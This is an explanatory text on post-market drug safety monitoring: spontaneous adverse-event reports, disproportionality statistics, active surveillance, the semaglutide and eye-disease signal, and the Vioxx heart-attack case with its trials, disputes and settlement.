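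Tests of individual changes can also miss their combined effect. If a company releases 20 features in succession and each increases the time people spend on the platform by 1%, the total increase is about 22%. Each experiment would have compared the newest version with the one before it, so none would have measured the total. A company could measure it by withholding every new feature from a random group of users for a year or more, but it would learn about harm only if it also measured something other than use.

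## How reports from users become a signal

When testing misses a harm, the patients who suffer it and the doctors who treat them are usually best placed to notice it. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harms after they are on the market, therefore starts largely from spontaneous reports, unsolicited reports of suspected harms from users, doctors or companies. In *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks people to report a suspected side effect even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it. This makes reporting easy, but it also means that a single report shows only that somebody suspected the medicine of causing harm.

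### From a patient to a regulator

On December 9, 2024, a consumer told the drug company Novo Nordisk about suicidal thoughts while taking semaglutide, which the company sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. A company that learns of a serious and unexpected event must report it to the FDA within 15 days, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was responsible. Novo Nordisk's own procedure required medical review by day 10. The case entered the medical reviewers' queue on December 16, but they did not review it until February 3, after FDA inspectors had noticed it. The company sent it to the FDA on February 5, 58 days after the consumer reported it.

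The FDA describes this case in a warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), along with others that the company had wrongly rejected. Staff rejected a report of a disabling stroke because the patient did not blame the drug, and a report of a death because it lacked a patient identifier, although inspectors found the identifier in the company's files. Some reports were more than 800 days late, according to BioSpace. Novo Nordisk (2026) replied that it had taken, and would continue to take, measures to address the FDA's observations. Such lapses matter more than they once did because, as Rawson (2016) points out in *Drug safety*, signals now tend to come from reports to manufacturers, whereas published case reports used to be the main source.

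Once a report arrives, the FDA codes the event in standard terms and adds it to a database. Reviewers then look for similar cases and ask whether the drug could plausibly have caused each one. They check whether the time between the first dose and the event makes sense, whether the event stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another illness could explain it. If the cases look convincing, the FDA can add the risk to its public list of potential signals and start a fuller assessment using trials and medical records. The assessment may lead to a new warning, a restriction, a withdrawal or no action.

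In August 2025 the FDA began publishing reports of adverse drug events daily instead of quarterly. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which is replacing seven databases that, according to the FDA, together received about 6 million reports a year. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that companies' reporting duties stayed the same. Outsiders can therefore see reports sooner, but harms that nobody reports are still missing. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* adds that it is unclear how the FDA will check the credibility of reports it publishes in real time.

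### How much goes unreported

Most suspected drug reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers found through intensive searches with those anyone had reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. The figure was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, so regulators heard of about one case in seven.

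Multiplying the number of reports to correct for underreporting gives only a rough estimate of the number of cases. If 6% of cases are reported, 10 reports imply about 170 cases. But in the middle half of the studies, 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, so 10 reports could easily mean 56 cases or 500. The 5% in the earlier examples is a reasonable middle value, but a poor basis for estimating how many cases a particular drug has caused.

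Doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions because they are busy, aren't sure the drug was responsible, or assume that somebody already knows. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found that knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting.

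Denmark provides a more recent check on the size of the problem. Nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION) is a loss of blood flow to the optic nerve that can permanently damage sight in one eye. Grauslund, Taha and colleagues (2024), in *Once-weekly semaglutide doubles the five-year risk of nonarteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*, searched national health registers and found 67 people with type 2 diabetes who had developed NAION between December 2018 and June 2024 after starting Ozempic. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* (2025), the first Danish reports of NAION arrived only in the summer of 2024. By October 2025 the agency had 15 reports involving Ozempic, which cover at most 22% of the 67 cases because some may concern people who developed NAION after the register search. Doctors had diagnosed the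 condition in these patients for more than five years without reporting it, probably because diabetes itself raises the risk and they had no reason to suspect the drug.

### Why counts of reports can mislead

Even if people reported every problem, a count of reports would not show how common problems are, because it leaves out the much larger number of people who took the drug without one. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, found 23 reports of NAION or similar conditions for semaglutide, 10 for its rival tirzepatide, 3 for liraglutide and none for dulaglutide. Semaglutide could be the most dangerous of the four, or more Australians could be taking it. News stories also affect the count, since a doctor who has just read about a suspected reaction is more likely to report the next case.

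Regulators partly get around this with disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all others. It starts from a two-by-two table:

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that mention the reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs:

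PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed the method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, using the United Kingdom's database of reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses it with the European Union's database. The usual criteria for a signal are a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies these criteria and corrects for testing many drugs and reactions at once.

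Suppose a regulator has 1,000 reports about a new drug and 1,000,000 about all other drugs. Liver failure is mentioned in 10 of the reports about the new drug and 1,000 of the reports about other drugs. Heart attacks are mentioned in 60 of the reports about the new drug and 40,000 of the reports about other drugs.

| | Share of the drug's reports | Share of other reports | PRR | Expected reports | Extra reports |
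|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver failure | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Heart attack | 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 40 | 20 |

Liver failure easily passes the test. Heart attacks fail it because their ratio is below 2, although they account for more than twice as many extra reports. If doctors reported both conditions equally often, the drug would be causing more than twice as many heart attacks as liver failures, but the regulator would investigate only the liver failures.

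A more sensitive rule described by EMA would catch the heart attacks. It requires three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR that lies above 1, and the interval in this example runs from about 1.17 to 1.92. But a more sensitive rule also produces more signals that somebody has to sort through. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals in three years of British reports even with their original criteria. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and only 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation.

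The PRR is also not a relative risk, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the reaction. Suppose the new drug also causes nausea, and patients send in another 1,000 reports about that. Liver failure now accounts for 10 of 2,000 reports, so its PRR falls from 10 to 5. The PRR for heart attacks falls from 1.5 to 0.75, so the drug appears to protect the heart, even though its effects on the liver and heart haven't changed.

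Spontaneous reports are therefore good at revealing rare, distinctive harms and bad at revealing an increase in something common. The history of drug withdrawals fits this. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that case reports were the best evidence behind 71% of the withdrawals, and that liver damage was the most common reason. Liver damage may rank first partly because drugs often cause it, but perhaps also because people notice it. Among drugs launched from 2000 to 2008, case reports were the best evidence behind only 35% of withdrawals, though just 26 of those drugs were withdrawn.

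### Two fast detections

Less than 11 months after RotaShield's release, CDC advised postponing vaccinations with it, which shows how well reporting can work. The vaccine's trials had found five cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who did not receive it. The difference could easily have been chance, but because of it officials knew what to look for when reports began to arrive.

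Officials acted much faster on Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA authorized it on February 27, 2021. On April 13, 45 days later, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause because of six cases of an unusual clotting disorder among roughly 6.8 million people who had received the single-dose vaccine. All six were women aged 18 to 48 whose symptoms had begun 6 to 13 days after the injection. They had clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The combination stood out because a shortage of platelets normally makes people bleed.

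It also helped that the EMA had linked the same combination of clots and low platelets to AstraZeneca's similar vaccine on April 7, and that American rules required vaccinators to report serious events after COVID-19 vaccinations, though they require no such reports for most medicines. The pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations gave officials time to warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this disorder worse. Officials lifted the pause after ten days and added a new warning to the vaccine. By then they had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million recipients. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine's use after confirming 60 cases, nine of them fatal.

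If the vaccine had caused six heart attacks instead, nobody would have noticed. At the background rate in the earlier examples, about 520 of the 6.8 million recipients would have had a heart attack within two weeks of the injection anyway.

### Active surveillance

To find an increase in a common condition, a regulator needs to know how many people took the drug and how many of them fell ill. In 2007, largely in response to Vioxx, Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which required the FDA to build a system that could analyze the records of 100 million people by 2012. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and became fully operational in 2016.

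In Sentinel, patients' records stay with their insurers and health systems, which arrange them in a common format. When the FDA has a question, it sends each of them the same computer program, and they return totals without names. The FDA can then compare the rate of a disease in new users of one drug with the rate in new users of another.

This kind of check can clear a drug as well as implicate it. Semaglutide is one of the GLP-1 drugs, and the FDA had received other reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking them. It used Sentinel to compare rates of self-harm between people who had started a GLP-1 drug and people who had started another kind of diabetes drug, 2,243,138 people in all. Patient Care Online (2026) reports that the FDA found no increase with GLP-1 drugs, and in January 2026 the agency asked companies to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from labels that carried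 one. The reports may still have been true, since some of the millions of people taking a popular drug would have had suicidal thoughts anyway.

In active surveillance, the sooner a regulator wants to detect a harm, the more often it has to test the data as they accumulate, and every test is another chance of a false alarm. If the regulator tests ten times at equal intervals, the chance of wrongly implicating a harmless drug rises from the usual 5% to about 19%, and with 50 tests to about 32%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test. With ten tests, a threshold of about 1% at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. But a real harm must also meet the stricter threshold, so some of the time saved by testing early is lost.

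Insurance records also often omit smoking and weight, and their diagnosis codes may be wrong. People who take a drug may already have been sicker than people who don't. The FDA can reduce this problem by comparing people who take different drugs for the same disease, but the result may then depend on which drug it chooses for the comparison.

### Semaglutide and NAION

NAION is harder to recognize as a side effect than liver failure, but easier than a heart attack. It is rare enough that a doctor might notice a cluster, but diabetes raises the risk and so could explain each case. NAION affects at most about 10 in 100,000 people a year, so a family doctor with 2,000 patients would see at most about one case every five years and would be unlikely to notice a pattern.

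In late summer 2023, neuro-ophthalmologists at a specialist eye hospital in Boston diagnosed NAION in three patients within a week and realized that all three were taking semaglutide, according to Mass Eye and Ear's *Popular Prescription Weight Loss Drugs Linked to Uncommon Blinding Condition* (2024). They then searched six years of the hospital's records. Among patients with diabetes, 17 of 194 who had been prescribed semaglutide developed NAION, compared with 6 of 516 on other diabetes drugs, according to *Semaglutide and the Retina*. They published the result on July 3, 2024.

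Analyses of the FDA's reports might not have led anyone to the condition. *A Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Ocular Adverse Events Associated with GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* calculated a reporting odds ratio, a measure similar to the PRR, of 1.46 for semaglutide and all eye problems combined between 2005 and 2024. An analysis of such a broad category can easily miss a rare condition, because reports of blurred vision and other common complaints will far outnumber reports of it.

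Later and mostly larger studies have generally found a smaller risk than the Boston one did, and they disagree with each other:

| Evidence | Drug and comparison | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital, Mass Eye and Ear | semaglutide against other diabetes drugs | 4.28 (1.62–11.29) |
| Danish registers, Grauslund and colleagues | Ozempic against no Ozempic | 2.19 (1.54–3.12) |
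| FDA's pooled trials | GLP-1 drugs against placebo or other drugs | about 1.7, from only 15 cases |
| Sentinel | GLP-1 drugs against DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.43 (1.02–2.01) |
| Sentinel | GLP-1 drugs against SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.19 (0.91–1.54) |
| US military health records | semaglutide against other diabetes drugs | 0.36 (0.25–0.51), an odds ratio |

The FDA's results come from Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026), and the military result comes from *Beyond efficacy*. DPP-4 and SGLT-2 inhibitors are two other types of diabetes drug.

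The Boston estimate is probably too high. The hospital treats unusually many people with rare eye diseases, the study's numbers were small, and the three patients who prompted it were probably included. Counting the cases that prompted a study tends to exaggerate the risk. The Sentinel figures may be too low for semaglutide, because they cover the whole class and other GLP-1 drugs may be safer. The military result, a reduction in NAION of almost two thirds, is surprising and hard to reconcile with the rest. *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy*, which drew on 14 databases covering 37.1 million adults with diabetes, also found a small increase. On balance, semaglutide probably does raise the risk, perhaps by between 20% and 100%.

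The pooled trials also show how little testing before release could have revealed. The FDA combined 126 trials with 134,253 patients and still found only 10 probable cases among people on GLP-1 drugs and 5 among the rest, with no more than a few in any single trial.

In June 2025, 11 months after the Boston study, EMA's safety committee concluded that NAION is a very rare side effect of semaglutide, causing about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take it for a year (EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025)). On November 9, 2026, 28 months after the study, the FDA (2026) required a warning for all GLP-1 drugs but called the risk "potential", so its warning is a borderline case of acknowledgement.

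The longest delay came before the Boston doctors noticed anything, which was more than five years after Ozempic was approved in 2017. The Danish registers might have revealed the risk sooner. By mid-2024, 67 of the Ozempic users in the registers had developed NAION, compared with about 31 expected at the adjusted rate for non-users. A third as much data would have shown about 22 cases against 10 expected, a difference that would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Use of the drug had grown almost tenfold in five years, so the registers probably held that much evidence around the middle of 2022, a year before the cluster in Boston. But the odds of one in 1,000 apply only if somebody was already looking at this drug and this disease. A regulator who tested 5,000 combinations of drug and disease would expect about five results that striking even if every drug were harmless.

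## Finding a cause when the harm is already common: Vioxx

Heart attacks are too common for spontaneous reports to have revealed the danger of Vioxx, so the evidence came from clinical trials. VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, was the first to find more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. For the next four years, Merck and its critics argued about whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

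### A painkiller designed to spare the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen and ibuprofen, block two enzymes called COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps maintain the lining of the stomach, so people who take these drugs regularly can develop ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues) cites an estimate that such complications killed 16,500 Americans a year. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1, as does its main rival, Celebrex (celecoxib). The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999, and annual sales reached $2.5 billion.

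The same selectivity could plausibly cause heart attacks. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while blood vessels rely mainly on COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which inhibits it. Older painkillers reduce both substances, but Vioxx reduces only prostacyclin. The pharmacologist Garret FitzGerald and his colleagues reported in 1999 that Vioxx and celecoxib lowered prostacyclin in healthy volunteers, as he recalls in a companion piece to Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004).

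Merck was already watching for clots by then. In 1998 it had introduced a standard procedure for committees to review possible cases in its Vioxx trials (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005, *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*).

### The VIGOR trial

VIGOR began in January 1999, four months before the FDA approved Vioxx, to test whether the drug was easier on the stomach than naproxen. It enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis at 301 centers in 22 countries. Half took 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, and half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The median patient spent nine months in the trial. There was no placebo group, presumably because few people with rheumatoid arthritis could go that long without a painkiller.

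| | Vioxx (4,047 patients) | Naproxen (4,029 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious stomach events (perforation, obstruction or major bleeding) | 16 | 37 |
| Heart attacks in the published paper | 17 | 4 |
| Heart attacks including three that the paper left out | 20 | 4 |

For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, the Vioxx group had about eight fewer serious stomach events and about six more heart attacks than the naproxen group. The death rate from heart and circulatory disease was 0.2% in both groups.

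The published paper made the heart attacks easy to overlook. For stomach events, it gave the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen. For heart attacks, it reversed the comparison and reported the risk on naproxen as 0.2 times the risk on Vioxx. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, sees no good reason for the switch and argues that it hid a nearly fivefold increase in heart attack risk on Vioxx.

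### Could naproxen explain the difference?

Naproxen, like aspirin, makes platelets less likely to clump together, and Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to this effect.

There was some reason to think that naproxen protected against heart attacks, as aspirin does. VIGOR excluded people who were taking aspirin, but about 4% of its patients had a history, such as an earlier heart attack, for which doctors would normally prescribe it. Eight of these patients had heart attacks, and all eight were taking Vioxx rather than naproxen. Naproxen would have protected patients with such a history most if it worked like aspirin, but Vioxx would also have harmed them most if it promoted clotting, so the pattern fits both explanations.

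The size of the difference was harder to explain. Naproxen alone could account for it only if the drug prevented 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the trial recorded only 24 heart attacks, so the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was wide, from 1.7 to 20. At the low end of that range, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 40% of heart attacks.

Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, wrote in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported the theory that it prevented heart attacks. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) later combined 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had 14% fewer heart attacks (confidence interval 1% to 25%). Merck-funded studies tended to find more protection than the others. If 14% is right, the fivefold difference in VIGOR would mean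 that Vioxx multiplied the risk by about 4.3. The observational studies may understate the effect of steady use, since people often take painkillers irregularly in everyday life, while 99% of VIGOR's patients took theirs on at least three quarters of the days.

Targum concluded that naproxen would be preferable to Vioxx as far as the heart was concerned, and this was true whichever drug caused the difference in heart attacks. Which drug was responsible did matter for anyone choosing between Vioxx and a different painkiller, or no painkiller.

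### From the first warning to withdrawal

An FDA advisory committee discussed the heart data on February 8, 2001. In May, Merck issued a press release titled "Merck Reconfirms Favorable Cardiovascular Safety of Vioxx." In August, Topol and two colleagues published a review of the evidence on Vioxx and celecoxib and called for a trial designed to measure the drugs' effects on the heart.

Nobody ran that trial. Topol complains that Merck answered every observational study linking Vioxx to heart attacks by saying that only randomized trials could settle the matter, but that it did not start a suitable one and the FDA did not ask it to. Meanwhile, Merck was spending more than $100 million a year on advertising to consumers. On April 11, 2002, the FDA instructed the company to add precautions about the heart to the label.

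The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could keep bowel polyps from returning. Researchers gave 1,287 people 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 people a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a confirmed clot-related event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 26 on the placebo, for a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19–3.11). There were 21 heart attacks on Vioxx and 9 on the placebo. Ten people died in each group. The safety board and steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months early, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on September 30, 2004.

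The trial's results, divided into two halves, seem to support Merck's claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months:

| Months of treatment | Events per 100 patient-years, Vioxx | Events per 100 patient-years, placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| 19–36 | 1.71 | 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |

But the relative risk rose mostly because the rate in the placebo group fell by two thirds. People don't normally have fewer heart attacks and strokes as they get older, so much of that fall was probably chance. If the placebo rate had stayed at 1.13, the relative risk in the second half would have been about 1.5. The first half had so few events that its results are also compatible with a doubling of the risk.

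The New England Journal of Medicine corrected the APPROVe paper in 2006. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant found that the data could not show that taking Vioxx for less than 18 months was safe. In a longer follow-up, 59 people in the Vioxx group and 34 in the placebo group had events, and HealthDay reports that the relative risk stayed broadly the same over time. Jüni and colleagues pooled trials and also found about the same relative risk in those lasting more than six months as in those lasting less. The risk therefore probably began within months, and was found late largely because it took time for enough events to accumulate.

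### How many people did Vioxx harm?

David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They counted sudden cardiac deaths and heart attacks that put people in the hospital.

Their estimate started from 106.7 million American prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses. They took a relative risk of 2 for the standard dose from APPROVe and 5 for high doses from VIGOR. For the background rate, they used 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, which came from other studies of people taking painkillers. Their result implies about 7.3 million patient-years of use, or 25 days per prescription:

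extra cases = 7.3 million × (0.824 × 1 + 0.176 × 4) × background rate

The 1 and the 4 are the relative risks minus one. High doses contribute almost half of the extra cases, so much of the estimate depends on VIGOR's comparison with naproxen.

Graham's team had also studied painkiller users who were members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care provider. They compared 8,143 people who had developed serious coronary heart disease with similar people who had not. The relative risk for Vioxx compared with celecoxib was 1.47 at standard doses and 3.58 at high doses, though only ten of the patients with heart disease were taking a high dose. With those figures, the formula gives about 49,000 to 76,000 extra cases. A preliminary version of the study, which the FDA posted in November 2004, gave a figure of 27,785 for the period up to 2003. "Tens of thousands" is a reasonable summary,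 but the evidence does not support much more precision.

Any such estimate depends heavily on how common heart attacks already are among the patients. Jüni and colleagues found a median rate of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years in the control groups of Merck's trials, compared with a rate of 11.6 among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's Medicaid program. More than 40% of the Vioxx users in that program had a history of cardiovascular disease. At the relative risk Jüni and colleagues estimated, Vioxx would cause one heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, but one for every 70 like those in the Tennessee program.

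Estimates of deaths are less certain. Graham's team noted that 44% of such cases in the United States were fatal, which would imply about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. But neither VIGOR nor APPROVe found more deaths from heart disease among people taking Vioxx, and only 27% of the cases in the Kaiser Permanente study were fatal.

National statistics are a poor way to find an effect of this size. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reports that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while Vioxx was on the market, and that the rise closely followed prescriptions for Vioxx and celecoxib. American hospitals were treating roughly 750,000 heart attacks a year, so a rise of 18.5% would mean about 140,000 more a year. Graham's estimate for Vioxx averages at most 26,000 a year. Most of the rise must have had other causes, probably including the broader definition of a heart attack that cardiologists adopted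 in 2000.

### What the trials could have shown earlier

Five weeks after the withdrawal, Jüni and colleagues published a pooled analysis of 18 randomized trials of Vioxx, adding the trials in the order their results became available. Before VIGOR, the trials had included 5,193 patients and 16 heart attacks, with no sign of a difference in risk between Vioxx and the control groups. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk with Vioxx was 2.30. A result at least that extreme had a 1% probability of arising by chance, which would just about meet the stricter threshold needed for ten repeated tests. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

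Ross and his colleagues pooled 30 trials with 20,152 patients. All the trials were placebo-controlled, so the effects of naproxen could not distort the result. They counted deaths from any cause as well as clot-related events.

| Data available by | Jüni: heart attacks, Vioxx against any comparison | Ross: clot-related events or deaths, Vioxx against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
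| June 2001 | | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
| End of 2001 | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) | |
| April 2002 | | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| September 2004 | | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

The figures are relative risks with 95% confidence intervals. Ross's estimate for December 2000 was large but could have been due to chance. Six months later, it had fallen to 1.35. Anyone who acted on the first estimate would have been right that Vioxx was harmful but would probably have overestimated the harm.

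The two analyses also overlap less than they appear to. Nearly half of the 52 heart attacks in Jüni's analysis occurred in VIGOR, so that analysis depends heavily on the trial whose meaning was in dispute. Splitting all of Jüni's data by what Vioxx was compared with makes the problem clear:

| Comparison | Relative risk of heart attack (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Naproxen | 2.93 (1.36–6.33) |
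| Other older painkillers | 1.55 (0.55–4.36) |
| Placebo | 1.04 (0.34–3.12) |

Merck could point out that the excess of heart attacks was largest against naproxen and almost absent against a placebo, as its theory predicted. Jüni and colleagues replied that differences at least this large between the three estimates would arise by chance 41% of the time. Both points were valid, because the placebo trials were too small and short to settle the question. Their result is compatible with anything from Vioxx preventing two thirds of heart attacks to Vioxx tripling them. If all three estimates were exactly right, naproxen would have prevented about 65% of heart attacks, which is hard to believe given the observational studies.

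### Was withdrawal justified in 2000?

Suppose that at the end of 2000 a regulator had thought Vioxx was equally likely to double the risk of a heart attack or to have no effect on it. With Graham's background rates, the expected harm would have been 4 to 6 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. In VIGOR, Vioxx prevented about eight serious stomach events over the same amount of use. For patients prone to ulcers, the expected benefits and harms were therefore similar. For patients with heart disease or healthy stomachs, Vioxx was probably a bad choice, especially since doctors could prescribe an older painkiller with a drug that suppresses stomach acid.

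Withdrawing Vioxx in 2000 would have been defensible, but the evidence did not clearly require it. Waiting 22 months to change the label is much harder to defend, as is not running a trial to settle the dispute. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a year-long trial with about 4,700 people in each group would probably have detected a doubling of the risk, and it could have finished in 2002. Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, 45 of them after December 2000, so most of the harm probably occurred while people were arguing about what VIGOR meant.

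The case for withdrawal became stronger over the next 16 months. By April 2002, the placebo-controlled trials in Ross's analysis showed a 39% increase in clot-related events and deaths that was unlikely to be due to chance. The FDA chose to change the label that month, but nobody outside Merck could have done the same analysis. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials, with 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe, were unpublished and became known only through litigation.

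Medical records might also have helped. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* looked at British patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure and checked whether they were more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier periods. Because this method compares each patient with their own past, differences between people who take different drugs can't explain the result, and no other painkiller is needed as a baseline. With data from the first two years after launch, the relative risk was 3.94. Those two years ended a year after VIGOR reached the FDA, so the records would not have detected the problem first, but they could have provided evidence that did not depend on a comparison with naproxen.

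The estimate of 3.94 is probably too high. When use of a drug is growing, patients are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, whether or not it harms them. With all the data, the same method gave 1.83, and an ordinary comparison with similar patients gave only 1.18. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for.

### Merck's defense and its internal documents

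Merck said it had diligently monitored and disclosed the heart risks. Its own pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients in 23 trials had found no significant increase in risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. In November 2004 its chief executive told a Senate committee that, before APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference from a placebo in confirmed heart events, according to Medical Xpress' *Adverse heart effects of rofecoxib may have been identified years earlier* (2009). KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* reports that Merck called Jüni's analysis "not comprehensive or new" and complained that it omitted two important studies. Merck also said Ross's methods were flawed. Ross and his coauthors were all current or former consultants to people suing the company.

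Part of this disagreement is about which events to count. Merck's chief executive referred to events that a committee had confirmed, while Ross included every event that a doctor in the trials had reported, plus all deaths. Ross's approach would count some heart attacks that never happened. Merck's pooled analysis combined heart attacks with strokes and some deaths. Jüni and colleagues found almost no increase in strokes in their trials, so combining strokes with heart attacks would have made the increase in heart attacks harder to see.

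Lawsuits against Merck then produced documents about the VIGOR paper, which had reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx when there had been 20. In December 2005, the journal's editors revealed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that a memo of July 5, 2000, had listed the other three. At least two of the VIGOR paper's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. The editors also found from a diskette that someone had deleted other data on heart problems two days before Merck's team first submitted the VIGOR paper.

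Merck replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after a cutoff date set in advance. But the paper's figures imply that it counted stomach events over about 2,700 patient-years in each group but heart attacks over only about 2,300, so the benefit had more time to accumulate than the harm.

The omission was a serious lapse in honesty, but it probably had little effect on what regulators believed. Adding the three cases raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, and the FDA published the full data in 2001. A more important problem was that the paper presented the result only as a benefit of naproxen and never discussed whether Vioxx might be harmful, although research on prostacyclin had already suggested how it could cause harm.

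Internal e-mails suggest that some people at Merck took that possibility seriously. In November 2004 The Wall Street Journal reported that a senior researcher had written that the risk was "clearly there." It also reported that a document for sales staff about difficult questions was titled "Dodge Ball Vioxx." Berman argues from such e-mails that Merck knew of the danger while promoting the drug. One researcher's alarm doesn't prove that the company had privately rejected the naproxen theory. But a company that suspects its drug causes heart attacks should at least test the suspicion, and Merck had the money and the patients to do so.

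### The settlement

In November 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle about 27,000 lawsuits. It did not admit fault, and it had won most of the cases that juries had decided.

One reason Merck did well in court is that nobody could tell whether Vioxx had caused a particular person's heart attack. If a drug has a relative risk of R, it causes roughly (R − 1)/R of the heart attacks among its users. For heart attacks in APPROVe, R was about 2.5, so Vioxx would have caused about 60% of them. With Ross's final estimate of 1.43, the share is 30%. American civil courts generally ask whether a product more likely than not caused an injury, so the same patient could win or lose depending on which estimate the jury believed.

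The settlement avoided this problem by using fixed criteria. Claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or a stroke caused by a clot, had received at least 30 Vioxx pills, and had probably taken the drug in the 14 days before it. Some of the people it paid would have had heart attacks even without Vioxx.

In 2011 Merck agreed to pay a further $950 million to the US government and states. It pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil settlement also covered allegations that Merck had made misleading statements about the drug's safety for the heart.

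### Celecoxib

If Vioxx caused heart attacks by lowering prostacyclin, celecoxib should have caused them too. In December 2004 the National Cancer Institute suspended a trial of celecoxib for preventing polyps because people taking it had 2.3 times as many serious cardiovascular events as people on a placebo. The increase was at least as large as the one APPROVe had found with Vioxx, but participants took 400 or 800 mg a day, and many arthritis patients take only 200.

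*Getting It Right* reports that an FDA panel nevertheless recommended keeping celecoxib and a related drug, valdecoxib, on sale, with the agency's most prominent type of warning and no advertising to consumers. The FDA later asked Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, but celecoxib stayed on the market.

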